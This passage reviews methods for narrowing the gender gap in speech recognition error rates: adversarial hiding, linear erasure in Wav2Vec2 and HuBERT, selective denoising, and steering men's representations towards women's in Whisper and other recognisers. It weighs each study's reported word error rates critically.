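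| Version | Women's WER | Men's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hiding | 5.31% | 8.00% | −2.69 |
| With hiding | 5.68% | 8.47% | −2.79 |

Hiding the groups made recognition worse for both women and men and slightly widened the gap in percentage points. Kim and colleagues still report a fairer system because they divide the gap by the higher error rate, which was men's. That ratio fell from 33.6% to 32.9%, but only because men's error rate rose. Three other versions with different settings also had higher error rates for both women and men than the version without hiding. This test therefore gives no reason to use the method for gender.

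Lin and colleagues warn that adversarial training can be unstable, and that a separate classifier can often still recover the trait that the training was meant to remove.

Linear erasure removes information about gender from a trained network by direct calculation. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, applied it to two recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. At each layer, they shifted the representations just enough to make the average for women equal the average for men. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can use that layer's output to tell women from men.

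The early layers largely recovered the erased gender information from more complicated patterns that the calculation had left in place, so the researchers had to erase it again after every layer. It stayed erased in the last two layers. Those layers had kept most of their gender information in the first and last frames of a recording, which often contain silence, and did not need it much to recognise words.

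| Recogniser and test | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% |
| Wav2Vec2, TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect on recognition as minimal, which is true of Wav2Vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech. They don't report separate error rates for women and men, so it is unknown whether erasure narrowed the gap or which group's speech accounted for the extra errors. Lin and colleagues describe a similar experiment that partly removed accent information from a finished recogniser. Both the overall WER and the gap between accents grew.

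### Changing a finished recogniser's reading of gender

Some remedies act only during transcription. Lin and colleagues describe one, DENOASR, that removes background noise from a recording only if its speech seems hard to understand. It narrowed the gap between women and men but slightly raised overall WER. This is consistent with noise affecting women's and men's voices differently, although cleaning only some recordings could also narrow a gap caused by unequal recording quality.

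Steering changes the network's internal representations instead of its input. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tested it on Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 without retraining them. On 1,500 English recordings from Common Voice, WER was higher for men than for women on all three models, by 0.8, 2.4 and 3.5 points respectively, so the researchers shifted the representations of men's speech towards those of women's.

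One way to find the direction is to subtract men's average representation at some layer from women's. Another is to train a probe to tell women from men and use the direction it relies on. During transcription, the program adds the same step to every frame of a man's recording:

new representation = old representation + α × direction / length of direction

A probe on a later layer then tests whether the recording is now classified as a woman's, and the word error rate (WER) shows whether the transcript improved.

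| Recogniser | Men's recordings that the next layer's probe labels female | Men's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 5.5% → 99.9% | 12.81% → 12.57% |
| Wav2Vec2 | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% → 36.88% |

Steering almost completely flipped the gender that the probe detected inside both recognisers. Whisper's transcripts improved slightly and Wav2Vec2's got slightly worse, though the change in Wav2Vec2 is well within chance. The flip lasted through Whisper's final layer but faded in Wav2Vec2, where by the last layer the probe labelled about 40% of the recordings female with or without steering.

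Whisper's improvement of 0.24 points is small, but it amounts to nearly a third of the gap between women and men on these recordings. Bourrel and colleagues first searched through many layers, directions and strengths, then reran 22 promising or instructive settings for gender, age and accent. Nine reduced the WER, with confidence intervals for the change entirely below zero, but none lowered it by as much as 0.7 points. Because the team chose these settings after trying many others, some of the successes may be luck, and Whisper's improvement may overstate what steering can do.

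Probing for gender and steering also worked best at different layers. In Whisper, the probe identified gender best at layer 9, while steering with the average difference worked best at layer 23, and the two sets of results were almost uncorrelated across layers. A recogniser can evidently carry information about gender that has little effect on its transcripts. The correlation that Attanasio and colleagues found between probe scores and the gender gap is therefore a weak reason to remove gender information from a model.

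Even a reliable version would be awkward to use, because the program steers only men's recordings and so needs the speaker's gender before transcribing. The study also did not systematically test whether the direction of steering mattered. Bourrel and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length, which would show whether moving men's representations towards women's helps more than moving them in a random direction.
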